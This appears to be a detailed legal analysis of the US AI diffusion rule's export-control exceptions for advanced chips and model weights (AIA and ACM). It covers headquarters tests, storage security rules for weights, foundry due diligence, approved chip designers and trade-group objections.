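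AIA probably did not cover chips for an American cloud company's site in Poland, because the site was outside Tier 1 even though the company's headquarters was in a Tier 1 destination. The company might have argued that AIA applied wherever it put the chips, since their owner was an entity located in Virginia. That argument is weak because the Bureau of Industry and Security described AIA as being for "certain types of end users in certain low-risk destinations." The Bureau also limited how much computing power a company with universal validated status could install outside Tier 1, and those limits would have been pointless if the company could have shipped unlimited chips to Poland under AIA.

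Universal status was the main route for a large site. A company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s worldwide could have put up to 28,000 of them (7 percent) in Poland and up to 100,000 (25 percent) in all countries outside Tier 1 combined. It had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center. For a smaller site, it could use the Low Processing Performance exception. If a Polish company was going to operate the servers, the American owner could count them against the Polish company's yearly allowance instead of its own.

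The American company could also apply for a license. According to Perkins Coie's summary, such applications had a presumption of approval because the applicant's customer was headquartered in a Tier 1 country. But BIS counted licensed chips by destination, so an American company's order might have left less of Poland's cap for Polish companies.

For example, a French company that met every condition could buy chips under AIA and rent them to an Indian developer for running models, or for training a model that ECCN 4E091 did not cover. With 2,000 H100s for a year, the developer could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the 4E091 threshold. The French company would have needed permission from BIS to let the developer train a closed model above that threshold. It would still have needed permission if it rented the chips to the developer's subsidiary in Paris, because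 the promise also covered companies whose ultimate parent was outside Tier 1.

The rule was less clear about fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. BIS let validated end users fine-tune a 4E091 model for outside customers if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. The AIA certificate had no such allowance. Since ECCN 4E091 counted fine-tuning as part of training, the French company might have broken its promise by renting out chips for even a small amount of fine-tuning.

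A cloud company in an allied country that used AIA accepted a limit on its business that did not apply to an American company working at home. A company that bought chips for a data center in Ohio, for example, was not importing them under AIA and signed no certificate. If an Indian developer wanted to train a 4E091 model there, BIS did not prohibit the training. It advised the cloud company to ask whether the developer planned to export the weights, and to apply for a license or tell the developer that it might need one.

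### Model weights

The second branch of AIA covered the weights of models in ECCN 4E091 and was the only license exception for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered weights more dangerous to lose than chips, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. For companies headquartered outside Tier 1, it planned to review license applications with a presumption of denial.

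ECCN 4E091 covered fewer models than its threshold suggests. It excluded models with published weights. It also excluded versions of those models if their further training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of the original training operations, whichever was higher. Closed models were excluded if they were trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on common benchmarks, so more of them would have dropped out of the category as published models improved. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

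Giving customers access to a model through an application programming interface (API) did not count as exporting its weights, so an American developer did not need AIA to sell a chatbot in Brazil. It did need AIA to store a copy of the weights on a server there. BIS expected that American developers might need to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well.

Under AIA, a company headquartered in a Tier 1 country could receive model weights anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. The same was not true of chips, so an American developer could send weights to its own data center in São Paulo under AIA but needed a different permission for the chips to run them on.

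The headquarters test for model weights was looser than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have intended. Paragraph (a)(3) allowed weights to go to entities headquartered in a Tier 1 destination "or" whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one. A German company with a Singaporean parent therefore met this test through its own headquarters, although it failed the test for chips. Read literally, the paragraph also covered a Chinese company's subsidiary headquartered in Germany. BIS ruled out both cases in the preamble, where it wrote that AIA could not be used to send weights to an entity whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside Tier 1. The preamble also fits the presumption of denial for such companies, since BIS is unlikely to have exempted from licensing the same transfers that it planned to refuse.

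AIA set no security standards for data centers that received chips, but it did for places that stored weights. These came from paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the guidelines for validated end users, though the facility did not itself need validated status. They included:

- security controls at the level the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with a yearly assessment by an accredited outside company;
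- a server area without windows, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- storage of the weights on devices that no other organization used; and
- vetting of staff with unescorted access, including the exclusion of people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country.

The operator also had to set a maximum output rate for every interface through which someone could reach the weights. If that rate would allow someone to extract all the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For weights that take up one terabyte, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Most useful connections to a model would therefore have needed this kind of API.

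It is not entirely clear whether the storage rules in paragraph (a)(3) applied to weights stored in Tier 1 destinations. The opening sentence of section 740.27 covered only chips and related software and technology, and paragraph (a)(3) was an "additional" authorization for weights. In the preamble, BIS described two authorizations for weights, one for entities located in Tier 1 destinations and another for Tier 1 companies located elsewhere. But the regulation made all weights "subject to the additional requirements in paragraph (a)(3)," so a developer sending weights to Germany would probably have had to meet the storage rules too. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to comply with the storage rules, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. That deadline had passed without BIS enforcing any of the rule by the time the Morrison Foerster alert reported the removal of ECCN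 4E091 in November 2026.

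## How did the exception for chip development and production work?

License Exception ACM let companies move covered chips among the firms that design, make and store them without applying for a license at each stage. It also covered related design files, software and computers. It did not cover the final sale to a customer who would run the chips, so the seller needed a separate authorization.

### Why one chip needed several permissions

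An AI chip usually crosses several borders before anyone uses it. Engineers in two or three countries may work on the design. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the design onto silicon wafers, usually in Taiwan. Other firms then cut the wafers into individual chips (called dies at this stage), package them with memory, test them and build them into servers.

The worldwide requirement applied to nearly all of these movements, even short ones. For example, a truckload of chips going from a test plant to a packaging plant in the same Malaysian industrial park needed authorization.

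Individual licenses would have been a poor fit for this trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security required applicants to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and it generally planned to limit each license to the quantity in that document and to one year. A designer that wanted to move packaging work from Malaysia to Vietnam because of a backlog would have had to apply again and wait.

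### What the exception allowed

The text of section 740.28 is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*. A shipment had to meet these conditions:

- The recipient would use the items to develop or produce eligible items, or would store them before they went on to the end user.
- The recipient was a "private sector end user," which ruled out government bodies and companies that a foreign government controlled.
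- The recipient was not in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent's was there.
- The finished items were for customers outside D:5 and Macau, unless BIS had authorized otherwise.
- The sender could account for the items going into and out of each facility.

Under ACM, the sender did not have to collect a certificate from the recipient or report to BIS, although AIA required these steps for some shipments. For goods leaving the United States, the sender entered ACM's code, C74, on the export filing.

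Part 772 of the EAR defines the two main purposes. "Development" means all the stages before serial production, including design, design research, layouts, building and testing prototypes, pilot production, and turning design data into a product. "Production" means all production stages, including product engineering, manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing, and quality assurance.

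The definitions of "development" and "production" cover a chip from the first design work to the final factory test. The EAR has a separate term, "use," for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing an item, so ACM did not clearly cover repairs. If a German customer returned a faulty server and the maker sent it to a plant in Malaysia for repair, the maker would have had to look to the older exception for servicing and replacement parts.

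Paragraph (a) is also awkwardly worded. It allows shipments for development, production "or storage (in a warehouse or other similar facility) prior to export" to the ultimate end user. If "prior to export" applied to all three purposes, ACM would not cover prototypes that engineers planned to test until they broke, because those chips would never reach a customer. BIS probably meant the phrase to limit only storage, since the preamble lists the same three purposes without it.

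BIS set no time limit on storage. A distributor could keep servers in a warehouse for a year while it looked for buyers, as long as it did not turn them on and rent them out.

### Which items were eligible

The list of eligible items was wider than AIA's in three ways, though they differed in practical value.

ACM's most useful addition was ECCN 3E001, the technology for developing and producing chips, which AIA left out. An American designer could use ACM to send the plans for a covered chip to its foundry in Taiwan.

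ACM also covered the less powerful chips in 3A090.b. License Exception ACA already allowed shipments of those chips to places like Vietnam, so ACM added little for the chips themselves. But ACA did not cover 3E001 technology. A designer that wanted a Vietnamese firm to help develop a 3A090.b chip could send the chips under either exception but could send the design files only under ACM.

The third addition was high-bandwidth memory (ECCN 3A090.c), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package and feeds it data quickly. Listing it probably made no difference when BIS adopted ACM. Under BIS's December 2024 controls, the memory needed a license only if it was going to D:5 or Macau, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, and ACM excluded all of those recipients. The entry would have become useful if BIS had later extended the memory controls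 to other countries.

Despite its name, ACM did not cover the machines that make chips, such as lithography and etching tools. BIS controls those under other ECCNs with their own rules.

On January 16, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a requirement that any 3A090.a chip shipped under the exception be designed by an approved or authorized designer.

### The recipient and the final customer

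Paragraph (c) applied the headquarters test to the ultimate consignee. BIS did not repeat AIA's special definition of "ultimate consignee", so the term had its usual meaning of the main recipient abroad, not a forwarding agent or other intermediary.

The difference matters because a chip designer often keeps ownership of its chips while other companies work on them. Under AIA's definition, an American designer would be the ultimate consignee of its own chips at a packaging plant. Under ACM, the ultimate consignee was most likely the plant, so whether the shipment qualified depended on who owned the plant.

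In 2016, for example, the Chinese packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics bought 85 percent of a plant in Penang, Malaysia, from the American chip designer AMD. AMD could not have used ACM to send covered chips there because the plant's ultimate parent was in China, but it could have sent them to an American-owned packager elsewhere in Penang. AMD had already needed a license to send them to the Tongfu plant since November 2023.

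A warehouse was a harder case. If a Chinese-owned logistics company ran a warehouse in Rotterdam, a cautious exporter would have treated the company as the ultimate consignee and chosen another warehouse. The company might have argued that it was only an intermediary, but the purpose of the shipment was storage, and the company was providing it.

The condition on final customers was looser in one respect. Paragraph (a) required them to be outside D:5 and Macau but did not mention their headquarters. Read literally, it would have let a plant in Malaysia package chips for a Chinese company's data center in Singapore. The Chinese company would have gained little, because the sale to Singapore still needed a license, and BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial.

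The words "unless otherwise authorized" at the end of the same paragraph also affected some chips for customers in China. For example, a company that planned to sell gaming cards in China under License Exception NAC could probably have used ACM to have a plant in Vietnam test them first, because the final sale had its own authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security omitted this qualification when it stated the condition in the preamble, but the regulation prevails.

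### One chip from design to sale

Suppose an American company designs a chip as powerful as the H100. In the table, this company is an approved designer, all the companies are privately controlled, and none has a parent in D:5 or Macau. The warehouse operator and the German buyer also have no parent outside Tier 1.

| Movement | Does AIA fit? | Does ACM fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Design files, from California to the company's engineers in India | No | Yes |
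| Final design files, from California to a foundry in Taiwan | No | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory, from South Korea to a packaging plant in Malaysia | No, but no license needed | Listed, but no license needed |
| Finished dies, from Taiwan to the packaging plant in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Packaged chips, from Malaysia to a server plant in Mexico | No | Yes |
| Servers, from Mexico to a warehouse in the Netherlands | Yes, with a certificate | Yes |
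| Servers, from the Netherlands to a German cloud company that will run them | Yes, with a certificate | No |

In the design case, the engineers in India receive 3E001 technology for a 3A090.a chip. AIA does not authorize this because India is not a Tier 1 destination and AIA does not cover this technology for any destination, so it would not apply even if the team were in Munich. ACM applies because design is part of development and the Indian office belongs to a private American company.

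To fabricate the chip, the foundry in Taiwan needs the final design files. These files are again 3E001 technology, so the designer sends them under ACM. If it also sends a few earlier chips for comparison, it can use either ACM or AIA for those. The foundry needs permission to ship the finished dies but not to make the wafers, because the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers, not to manufacturing itself.

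The Korean memory maker can ship its memory to Malaysia with no license required (NLR). But once the plant packages the memory with the processor, the finished product is a 3A090.a chip and comes under the worldwide license requirement.

The foundry reexports the dies from Taiwan to Malaysia for packaging. ACM applies because assembly and testing are part of production. AIA does not apply because the plant is in Malaysia, and this would be true even if an American or Taiwanese company owned it. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security brought back a license requirement for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, in a rule that left ACM in place.

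The Mexican plant makes servers, not chips, but the servers are themselves eligible items under ECCN 4A090.a, so assembling them counts as production. If the designer had chosen a plant in Texas, the chips would not have needed an exception to be shipped there, because a shipment into the United States is not a reexport.

Both exceptions cover storing the servers in the Dutch warehouse, but ACM is the more natural choice. Under ACM, the sender needs no certificate but must be able to account for the servers. Under AIA, the owner must sign a certificate promising not to misuse them. If the American designer still owns the servers, it would in effect be making that promise to itself.

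ACM authorized the earlier movements but does not cover the sale to the German cloud company, because the company will run the servers for its customers, which is not development, production or storage. The seller must therefore check the buyer's location, headquarters and ultimate parent. If the buyer passes, the seller can use AIA.

The last step would be harder with a buyer outside Tier 1. The Low Processing Performance exception would be the obvious choice for a Brazilian company that wanted a few hundred chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it to shipments that went directly to the ultimate consignee and said it was not available for sales through distributors. The American company could therefore use it to ship from its own stock in the Dutch warehouse, but a distributor that had bought the servers for resale could not.

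That exception did not cover in-country transfers either. For example, a Swiss-owned company in Amsterdam that wanted 100 chips from the same warehouse could not use AIA because its parent was Swiss, and it could not use the small-order exception because the chips were already in the Netherlands. The seller could have shipped the same order from Mexico or the United States, so the gap looks more like an oversight than a policy.

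### Which companies counted as private

Paragraph (d) defined a private sector end user as either an individual who was not acting for a foreign government, or a commercial firm "not wholly owned by, or otherwise controlled by any government." In both cases, BIS made an exception for the US government.

BIS appears to have adapted the definition from License Exception ENC, the older exception for encryption items, which uses almost the same wording and also covers development and production. Neither definition specifies how large a government's stake must be to count as control.

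GlobalFoundries is a contract chipmaker based in New York State, with plants in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In early 2025, Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, held about four-fifths of GlobalFoundries' shares, which is normally enough to choose the board. GlobalFoundries has told investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules.

GlobalFoundries probably did not count as a private sector end user, even though it makes chips for the US military. It could have argued that a sovereign fund is a commercial investor and not a government, but that argument is weak because BIS wrote "any government" and did not exempt governments that invest for profit.

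AIA would probably not have helped either, because GlobalFoundries' ultimate parent was in Abu Dhabi. A designer would most likely have needed an individual license to send the plans for a covered chip to GlobalFoundries' plant in Dresden, with a presumption of approval because the plant was in Germany. This would have had little practical effect, because GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018 and does not make processors like the H100.

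TSMC also had a government shareholder, Taiwan's National Development Fund, which owned about 6 percent of the company and held one of its ten board seats. That is well short of control by any ordinary measure. The exception's purpose also suggests that BIS did not intend to exclude TSMC. BIS wanted to limit the rule's effect on supply chains, and it could hardly have done so while excluding the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

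**STMicroelectronics** falls between the two. The Italian state and a French state investment bank each own half of a holding company that has about 27.5 percent of STMicroelectronics' shares. No other shareholder has as large a stake, so the two governments have a lot of influence if they agree. But "controlled by any government" could mean control by a single government, and neither Italy nor France has more than half of the holding company.

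The EAR's antiboycott rules, in part 760, are a possible guide. They presume that an American company controls a foreign affiliate if it owns more than 50 percent of the voting shares, or at least 25 percent when nobody else owns as much. By that standard, Abu Dhabi would control GlobalFoundries and Taiwan would not control TSMC. The holding company would control STMicroelectronics, but it would remain unclear who controls the holding company. BIS did not apply the antiboycott standard to ACM, so an exporter with a case like this would have had to ask BIS for advice.

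US government support did not disqualify a company, because the definition does not count US government control. The government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, but even full ownership would not have disqualified Intel.

The definition also covered a firm's "subsidiary and parent firms, and other subsidiaries of the same parent." The safest reading is that a company had to consider its whole corporate group, so a small packaging firm could not qualify if a foreign state owned its parent, even if the firm's own business was commercial.

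Some research organizations did not fit the definition. Imec, a large chip research center in Belgium, is a nonprofit, and universities are not normally commercial firms. These organizations could receive covered chips under AIA if they were in a Tier 1 destination. They would have needed an individual license for 3E001 design technology, which is surprising because the exception for chip manufacturers covers development.

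### Keeping count of the items

Paragraph (e) required exporters, reexporters and transferors to have a system that could account for the number of controlled items going to a facility and later leaving it. They had to keep separate records for each facility and update them at least every six months.

Suppose the foundry in Taiwan sends 40 wafers to the Malaysian plant, with 60 usable dies on each, so 2,400 dies arrive. Over the next few months, the plant sends 2,000 packaged chips to Mexico and scraps 150 that fail their tests. The records should then show:

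2,400 − 2,000 − 150 = 250 chips still at the plant

If a count finds only 200, then 50 are missing. At the H100's rating, those 50 chips have a combined TPP of about 790,000.

The number of "items" changes during production. In the example, 40 wafers become 2,400 dies, and in Mexico 2,000 chips become 250 servers if each server holds eight. A useful system would have to follow individual chips through each change and record those that the plant destroyed. BIS did not prescribe a method for doing this or mention scrap.

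The duty fell on the company that sent the items, but the plant that received them had much of the information. The foundry in Taiwan would know how many dies it had shipped to Malaysia, but would have to learn from the plant or the designer how many chips had left. Section 740.28 did not require the plant to provide that number, so the sender would have needed a contract term requiring it. The plant had a similar duty when it sent the packaged chips to Mexico, because it was then the reexporter.

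The American designer would probably have run one tracking system for the whole supply chain, since it usually owns the chips throughout and already tracks them for business reasons. The accounting duty might then have required little more than keeping its inventory reports in a form that BIS could check. A distributor that used several independent warehouses would have had more work.

Companies had to keep these records and give them to BIS on request, but they did not have to submit them otherwise. BIS would therefore not have known from ACM records how many chips were in Malaysia at any time unless it asked for them.

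### Why the shipments did not count toward country caps

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that ACM shipments would not count toward the caps for countries in the middle group. This follows from its plan to count only licensed chips, since a shipment under an exception has no license.

It also fits the purpose of the caps. BIS described them as limits on each country's "installed base," meaning the computing power in place there. Chips in a packaging plant are not installed anywhere and usually leave within weeks.

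If chips sent to a country for packaging had counted toward its cap, a Malaysian plant that packaged 200,000 chips like the H100 in a year would have used up Malaysia's three-year cap of about 50,000 in three months. BIS would then have refused licenses for Malaysian data centers that had not yet received any chips.

For example, if a state-controlled company in Singapore did not qualify for ACM and needed an individual license to package 30,000 chips, those chips would apparently have counted toward Singapore's cap. BIS allowed for "attrition," meaning that chips a company relocated or resold would stop counting, so the total should have fallen as the chips left. But BIS did not explain how it would learn that they had left, so the total could have stayed too high for some time.

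### Testing chips and training models

Companies could test chips under ACM but could not use them to train AI models for other purposes. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the exception was not available if the "ultimate end use" was training an AI model, or any other activity unrelated to developing, producing or storing eligible items.

The regulation does not mention training, but its list of eligible items has almost the same effect as an explicit exclusion. The list includes chips, computers and related software and technology, but not model weights. Building a model is therefore not the development of a listed item, even though it is "development" in the everyday sense.

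A good test of an AI chip is often hard to distinguish from training. A server plant may run heavy workloads on each machine for a day or two so that weak parts fail before delivery. A chip designer may train a standard model on a new chip to measure its speed and compare it with rival products. In both cases, the chips perform the same operations they would in a commercial training run.

The words "ultimate end use" help distinguish testing a server from using it to train a model for sale. If the Mexican plant trains a small model on each server for 24 hours, deletes the result and ships the server, its purpose is to produce a working server. If the plant links 2,000 of the chips together for three months and sells the finished model, its purpose is to train the model, even if it calls the work a test. In less clear cases, an exporter would have to consider how long the run lasted, how many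 chips it needed for an engineering result, and what happened to the model afterward.

Chip designers also use AI chips in their own work. An American company might send 500 H100s to its engineers in India to simulate the circuits of its next product. ACM probably covered this, because paragraph (a) allowed shipments "for" the development of eligible items. That wording can include tools used in development as well as the chips being developed, and the company's next product would be an eligible item.

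The same engineers might also have wanted to train an AI model that arranges circuits on a chip. The regulation seems to have allowed this, because the model would help them develop a covered chip. But the preamble names training as a use the exception did not cover. The preamble's phrase "any other activity not related to" development could mean that BIS intended to exclude only unrelated training, which would reconcile the two texts. An exporter would have been wise to get advice from BIS before relying on that reading.

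ACM also did not cover running a finished model unless it served one of the permitted purposes. A packaging plant could run one to look for defects in the chips it was inspecting, but it could not use the customer's chips to run a general office chatbot for its staff.

A company that wanted to use chips for a different purpose after delivery needed new permission, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. If the Malaysian plant had decided to keep 100 chips for its own data center after testing them, it would have needed an individual license, even though the chips had not moved and the plant had received them lawfully. A privately controlled Taiwanese plant with no foreign parent could have made the same change under AIA after signing the certificate.

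## Why did both exceptions depend on who designed the chip?

The foundry that makes a chip often has to rely on its customer's description of how powerful the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried that a front company could order AI chips from a foreign foundry by describing them as something weaker. It therefore allowed 3A090.a chips to ship under AIA or ACM only if an "approved" or "authorized" company had designed them.

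The condition was part of a longer rule of January 16, 2025, about how foundries check their customers, usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Companies had to comply with it from January 31, 2025, before the May 15 date for most of the AI diffusion rule. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary, the new checks added to those foundries already had to make.

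### What a foundry can and cannot see

A foundry knows the manufacturing process and the size of each die, but it may not know how fast the finished chip will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

A customer can also order dies that each fall below the 3A090.a thresholds, then pay a company other than the foundry to join several of them in one package that may exceed the thresholds.

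Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors. But BIS later concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the thresholds, and the warning sign did not cover them.

BIS wrote that the danger was "not hypothetical" and that Chinese buyers had used shell companies, though it named none. The best-known case became public in 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

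### The presumption that a chip is an AI chip

BIS responded by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that a chip fell under ECCN 3A090.a unless they had good evidence otherwise. The presumption, in Note 1 to that entry, covers logic chips (chips that process data) made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat, and nearly all chips at these nodes have them.

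When a foundry or an outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) company wants to ship such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item "designed or marketed for datacenters." The processor in a recent smartphone meets the definition, so the presumption applies to far more than AI chips. The presumption does not apply to other sellers, such as distributors.

The words about data centers matter because a foundry that could not overcome the presumption could not use the older exceptions NAC and ACA. It also could not use an exclusion from 3A090.a for chips that have a TPP below 4800 and are for uses other than data centers.

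As first adopted, the note gave the foundry or OSAT company three ways to overcome it:

- An approved or authorized designer supplied a data sheet, or a similar statement of TPP and performance density, showing that the chip was not in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, and attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
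- An approved OSAT company packaged the chip and attested to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS gave no figure for 2028. It probably meant 35 billion, but under a literal reading the limit would have dropped back to 30 billion that year.

The count is an estimate. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adds up the results for every advanced logic die in the package. For a 300-square-millimeter die and a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimeter:

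300 × 90 million = 27 billion

One such die passes, but a package with two of them has 54 billion transistors and fails. The method tends to overstate the transistor count because real designs do not fill every part of the die as densely as possible. In borderline cases, the foundry can estimate the count from the customer's layout file.

The note also contains a drafting mistake. Under its last paragraph, foundries are to presume that a chip is in 3A090.a if the package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the presumption applies to packages that exceed the limit, which is the only reading that fits the rest of the note.

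### Approved and authorized companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security named 33 approved designers in supplement no. 6 to part 740. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Cerebras. The rest include MediaTek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany and Sony of Japan. The Bureau also named 24 approved OSAT companies in supplement no. 7. Some of them, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, are better known as chipmakers but also package chips.

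A company that wants to join either list emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion. It must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to, and neither it nor its ultimate parent can be headquartered in D:5 or Macau. In the request, the company describes its owners, its ties to governments and militaries, and the advanced chips it expects to handle. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

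The End-User Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, then looks at the company's record and its home country's export controls. The government can suspend or revoke a listing, and a listed company must report significant changes. A rejected company can apply again, and the refusal does not create a new license requirement.

Authorized designers did not at first need BIS's approval. A designer qualified if it met these conditions:

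- It had its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two of the EAR's lists of partner countries.
- It was not located in D:5 or Macau and had no ultimate parent headquartered there.
- It agreed to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry would pass on to BIS.

The foundry had to report every quarter on the 3A090.a chips it made for each authorized designer, including product names and quantities. It also had to send BIS a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the designer lacked a website, shared an address with a military facility, or was paying more than the market price. If any answer was "yes", the foundry had to resolve the concern before going ahead with the sale. BIS placed the duty on foundries because only a few foundries can make these chips, while many companies design them.

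BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Originally, a designer that had not applied for approved status would have lost its authorized status after April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers.

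After that date, a designer that has applied can remain authorized, but only until 180 days after it applied. Read literally, this penalizes early applicants. A company that applied on July 1, 2026, would reach the 180-day limit on December 28, before the provisional period began, while one that applied on December 31 would be covered until June 29, 2027. BIS can avoid the problem by deciding the early applications first.

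The table reflects the April 2026 change. The row on AIA and ACM applies to shipments that meet the other terms of the exception.

| | Approved designer | Authorized designer | Any other designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can its data sheet overcome the presumption? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the foundry report its 3A090.a chips every quarter? | No | Yes | No |
| Could its 3A090.a chips move under AIA or ACM? | Yes | Yes | No |
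| When does the status end? | When the government removes the listing | After December 31, 2026, or 180 days after an application if the designer has applied | Not applicable |

### Why the exceptions needed the same test

A data sheet can overcome the presumption only for a chip that is below the thresholds. An H100 is a 3A090.a chip regardless of Nvidia's status, so exporting it still required a license or an exception. Other companies could ship H100s under AIA and ACM because Nvidia was on the approved list.

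Without a condition on the designer, ACM would have undermined the presumption. Suppose a front company in Malaysia ordered a chip from TSMC and claimed that it was for cars. If TSMC could not confirm this, it would have had to treat the chip as 3A090.a. It could then still have shipped the chip to the front company under ACM, as a shipment for development or production. BIS did not give this example, but it wrote that the condition would ensure that foundries using ACM worked only with low-risk companies.

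The condition was narrower than that aim in one respect. It applied to 3A090.a chips and to certain encryption items in 5A002.z and 5A992.z.1 (the WilmerHale summary gives the second code as 5D992.z.1), but the amended lists of eligible items did not attach it to computers in 4A090.a or to chip design technology in 3E001. A seller therefore could not use AIA to send an unlisted designer's chips to a German buyer, but the rule, read literally, let it send the same buyer a server containing those chips. This may have been deliberate, because the presumption did not apply to servers either and BIS was mainly concerned with orders placed at foundries.

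### Two start-ups

Suppose a Dutch start-up designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000. The start-up has no foreign parent and is not on the approved list. A foundry in Taiwan will make the chip, and a plant in Malaysia will package it.

The Netherlands is in Country Group A:5, so the start-up could become an authorized designer by agreeing to give the foundry the required information. The foundry could then send the dies to Malaysia under ACM, and the start-up could sell the finished chips to a German cloud company under AIA. The start-up's main extra burden compared with a large rival such as Nvidia would be the vetting form and the quarterly reports, which the foundry would file.

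If BIS did not approve the start-up before its provisional status ran out, the start-up would lose both exceptions for the chip. Under the worldwide requirement, even a shipment from Taiwan to the start-up's own office in the Netherlands would then need an individual license.

A start-up in Singapore with the same chip would have been worse off from the beginning. Singapore is in Country Group A:6 but not in A:1 or A:5, so the company could not have been an authorized designer, no matter how much information it offered. It could have sent its design files to the foundry in Taiwan under ACM, because the condition did not cover design technology. But the foundry could not have used ACM to send the finished dies to a packaging plant, even one in Japan. The Japanese plant also could not have used AIA to send the packaged chips to a buyer in Germany, even though the plant and the buyer were both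 in Tier 1 destinations.

The Singaporean company could have applied to become an approved designer, since only companies with ties to D:5 or Macau were barred. Unlike the Dutch start-up, it would have had no provisional status while it waited for approval, so each of these shipments would have needed a license. Israel, which has a large chip design industry, is also outside A:1 and A:5, so an Israeli start-up would have had no provisional status either.

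Switzerland, Poland and India were outside Tier 1 but in A:5, so a start-up in any of them could be an authorized designer. A Swiss designer's chips could therefore go under AIA to a Dutch data center, but not to the designer's own data center in Zurich.

### What the chip industry objected to

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chipmakers, argued that the presumption caught too many ordinary chips and asked BIS to exempt those with fewer than 10 billion transistors (SIA, 2025). Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2017, has about 21 billion.

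BIS's worry that buyers could combine small dies is a reasonable objection to a simple cutoff. But SIA also proposed a narrower version, which would exempt chips under the cutoff only if they had no high-bandwidth memory or equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. That would deny the exemption to most chips that a buyer could usefully combine for AI, while sparing foundries a good deal of paperwork on the rest.

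SIA also wanted relief for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It said a batch usually contains only a few hundred dies of each design, too few to support AI applications. It suggested a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Even 600 dies as powerful as the H100 would be less than a tenth of the roughly 8,000 needed to train a 4E091 model in a year. But SIA proposed no yearly limit, so a front company could have placed repeated orders.

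Another objection was that the attestation was required too early. If a designer was neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needed the OSAT company's attestation before it could ship the wafers for packaging. But the OSAT company could not examine a finished package until it had received and packaged the wafers. SIA called an accurate attestation at that stage "impossible" and asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSAT companies. The OSAT company could base its attestation on the planned package, but it would then be relying partly on the customer's plans, which is the kind of evidence BIS was trying to avoid.

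SIA raised several smaller points as well:

- Foundries fill empty areas of a chip with "dummy" transistors that do no computing, and BIS had not made clear whether these counted. The note's instruction to count "both active and passive" transistors suggests that they might.
- BIS had not said whether a subsidiary of an approved company was also approved. SIA wanted it to be, and warned that foreign packagers would otherwise take the business.
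- A company that only tests chips cannot verify how many transistors are in a package, so SIA wanted BIS to reserve approved OSAT status for companies that do the packaging.
- Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and SIA saw no reason to presume that these were AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the burden to be modest because designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for most of the foundries' revenue and could keep ordering without a license. It estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more license applications a year, along with 1,704 other submissions to BIS or between companies. The extra applications would fall mostly on designers elsewhere, such as those in Singapore or Israel.

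### The November 2026 change

Under the original note, even a designer that could never be approved or authorized could sometimes get its chips without a license. A Chinese company could order an advanced chip from TSMC, and if TSMC or an approved OSAT company packaged it and counted fewer than 30 billion transistors, the presumption no longer applied. The chip could then go to China without a license if no other control covered it or its buyer.

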